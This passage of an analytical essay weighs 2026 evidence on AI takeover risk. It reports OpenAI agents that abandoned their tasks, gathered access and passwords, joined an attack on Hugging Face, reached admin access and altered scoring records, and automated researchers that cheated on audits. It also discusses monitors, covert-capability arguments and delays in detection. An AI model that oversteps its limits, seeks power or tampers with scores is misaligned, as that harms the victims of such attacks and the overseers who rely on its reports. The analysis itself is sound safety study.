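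The detail most relevant to the strong reading is that some agents gave up on their own tasks and began collecting access and passwords that might be useful to the group. Bostrom and Russell had predicted that agents would seek such means whatever their goals, and these agents did so for a test score. METR had reported in June that agents often deceived people or overreached on hard tasks, but that it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which they had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. The July attack was a far more serious example of overreaching, but neither account of it describes agents planning to keep power after the test.

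Agents also tried, clumsily, to deceive the scoring program. They looked for ways to alter the records of what they had done, and Wijk and colleagues found small alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Somebody who expected a treacherous turn should have predicted behaviour like this. But the agents discussed it in their reasoning, where people could read it, so they were very unlike the patient deceiver that Bostrom imagined.

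These findings have limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis, and they say the agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, though the investigators say that, apart from the removals they noted, it took out nothing important to their conclusions.

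### How well the developers kept control

OpenAI did stop the agents, which an optimist can fairly count as evidence of control, but the timing weakens that evidence. The attack began on 11 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July. By then the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. A team at OpenAI had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet as early as late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's technical report that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

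OpenAI points out that it had not applied the protections its customers' systems have. When it later gave a model the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure during the same test fell by more than a factor of 100. The company also says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI reached this conclusion afterwards, when it knew what to look for, but even a much smaller effect would be encouraging.

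This supports Pope and Belrose's view that developers have powerful tools, and also Byrnes's objection that people may not use them. OpenAI had written and tested these protections but left them off while measuring the hacking ability of a very persistent model.

By August the company had paused part of its training, quarantined the model and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect institutions to keep AI under control, could cite this as a case of a company making a real sacrifice after an accident. Their argument would be stronger if the company had acted on what its own staff saw in May.

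OpenAI could still end the test runs, and did, so the incident was not a lasting loss of control. The company calls it a "warning shot" and says that current models make loss-of-control incidents possible.

### Evidence that alignment is improving

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and the model's *System Card* (2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model had the best results so far on an automated audit that puts models through thousands of simulated situations. It was much less likely than other recent models to exceed the limits it was given or to do things that are hard to undo. Anthropic had also extended its alignment tests to cover impossible tasks and situations based on real incidents.

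Because Opus 5.5 is more capable than its predecessor, Opus 5, this result counts against the view that misbehaviour has to increase with ability. However, when tested as an agent without its usual safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. That is mainly a concern about misuse, since a system that does what a criminal asks is still under somebody's control.

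The audit's value as evidence depends on whether Opus 5.5 could have faked its good behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives the rating of "low", and its argument starts with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. This is the right sort of answer to Danaher's problem, because if a model probably couldn't keep up a deception, its good behaviour is fairly strong evidence that it is not trying to deceive.

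But the answer will become less convincing as models improve. The report acknowledges that models might be better at acting covertly than Anthropic believes, may recognise tests more often, and might change suddenly in their abilities and tendencies as they grow. It also relies partly on experience with earlier Anthropic models, which would be a poor guide after a sudden change.

Anthropic rated the risk "very low" for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, but the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 again received the higher rating of "low". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with that rating in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

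Outsiders cannot easily check such ratings. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed one section of Anthropic's risk report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

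Chen, Wen and Kirchner provide a different kind of evidence in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to run teams of AI agents as alignment researchers. Each team worked on one known fault, such as deception, power-seeking or flattering the user, in a small, openly available model. The agents read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on a single chip, and used the score to choose what to try next.

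For all ten faults, the best method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents' best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced human researchers, but the comparison was rather unfair because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents could pick the best of about 150 attempts.

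In the experiment most relevant to Pope and Belrose, a weaker system helped to align a stronger one. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher on a general index of ability (158 against 156). After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released after full training. This supports the idea that each generation of AI can help people control the next. However, the difference in ability was tiny and the early version had already had some training in good behaviour, so the result provides little evidence about a system far more capable than its trainers.

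The method also requires a measurable fault. If a model had a hidden aim that no test revealed, the agents would have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues did not check whether their gains would persist through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training that had strengthened bad habits in OpenAI's research model.

Monitors confirmed that automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by testing the same model again in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues did not report a method from any of these attempts. They warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection might tamper with the scoring itself.

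### What the evidence does to each reading

None of these systems is a superintelligence. Observing them shows most directly whether capable agents stay within their instructions and how quickly developers notice when they don't.

The July attack supports the strong reading only slightly, because people who reject that reading could also have expected something like it. Suppose someone gives the strong reading a 30% chance and thinks an incident of this kind was 95% likely by now if the reading is right and 70% likely if it is wrong. After the attack, she should raise her estimate to about 37%. The alignment results should then bring it part of the way back down, or further if she thinks current models are bad at pretending.

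The attack should change the mind of someone who trusted agents to keep to their instructions by default. If he was 80% sure they would, and thought such an incident was 10% likely if he was right and 70% likely if he was wrong, he should now be about 36% sure. If he replies that the safeguards were off, that is a good reason to expect fewer incidents among ordinary customers, but it should not restore his confidence in the agents themselves, since the safeguards exist because nobody can rely on agents to behave without them.

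The weak reading now rests on observation as well as intuition. Before 2026, its best support was people's long experience of powerful strangers and some harmless faults in games and laboratories. Then hundreds of agents took part in an attack that many of them recognised as out of bounds, and OpenAI, which ran them, found out after the victim did. The claim that people would fail to stop a much more capable system still rests on inference, because OpenAI did begin stopping these agents eight days after the attack started.
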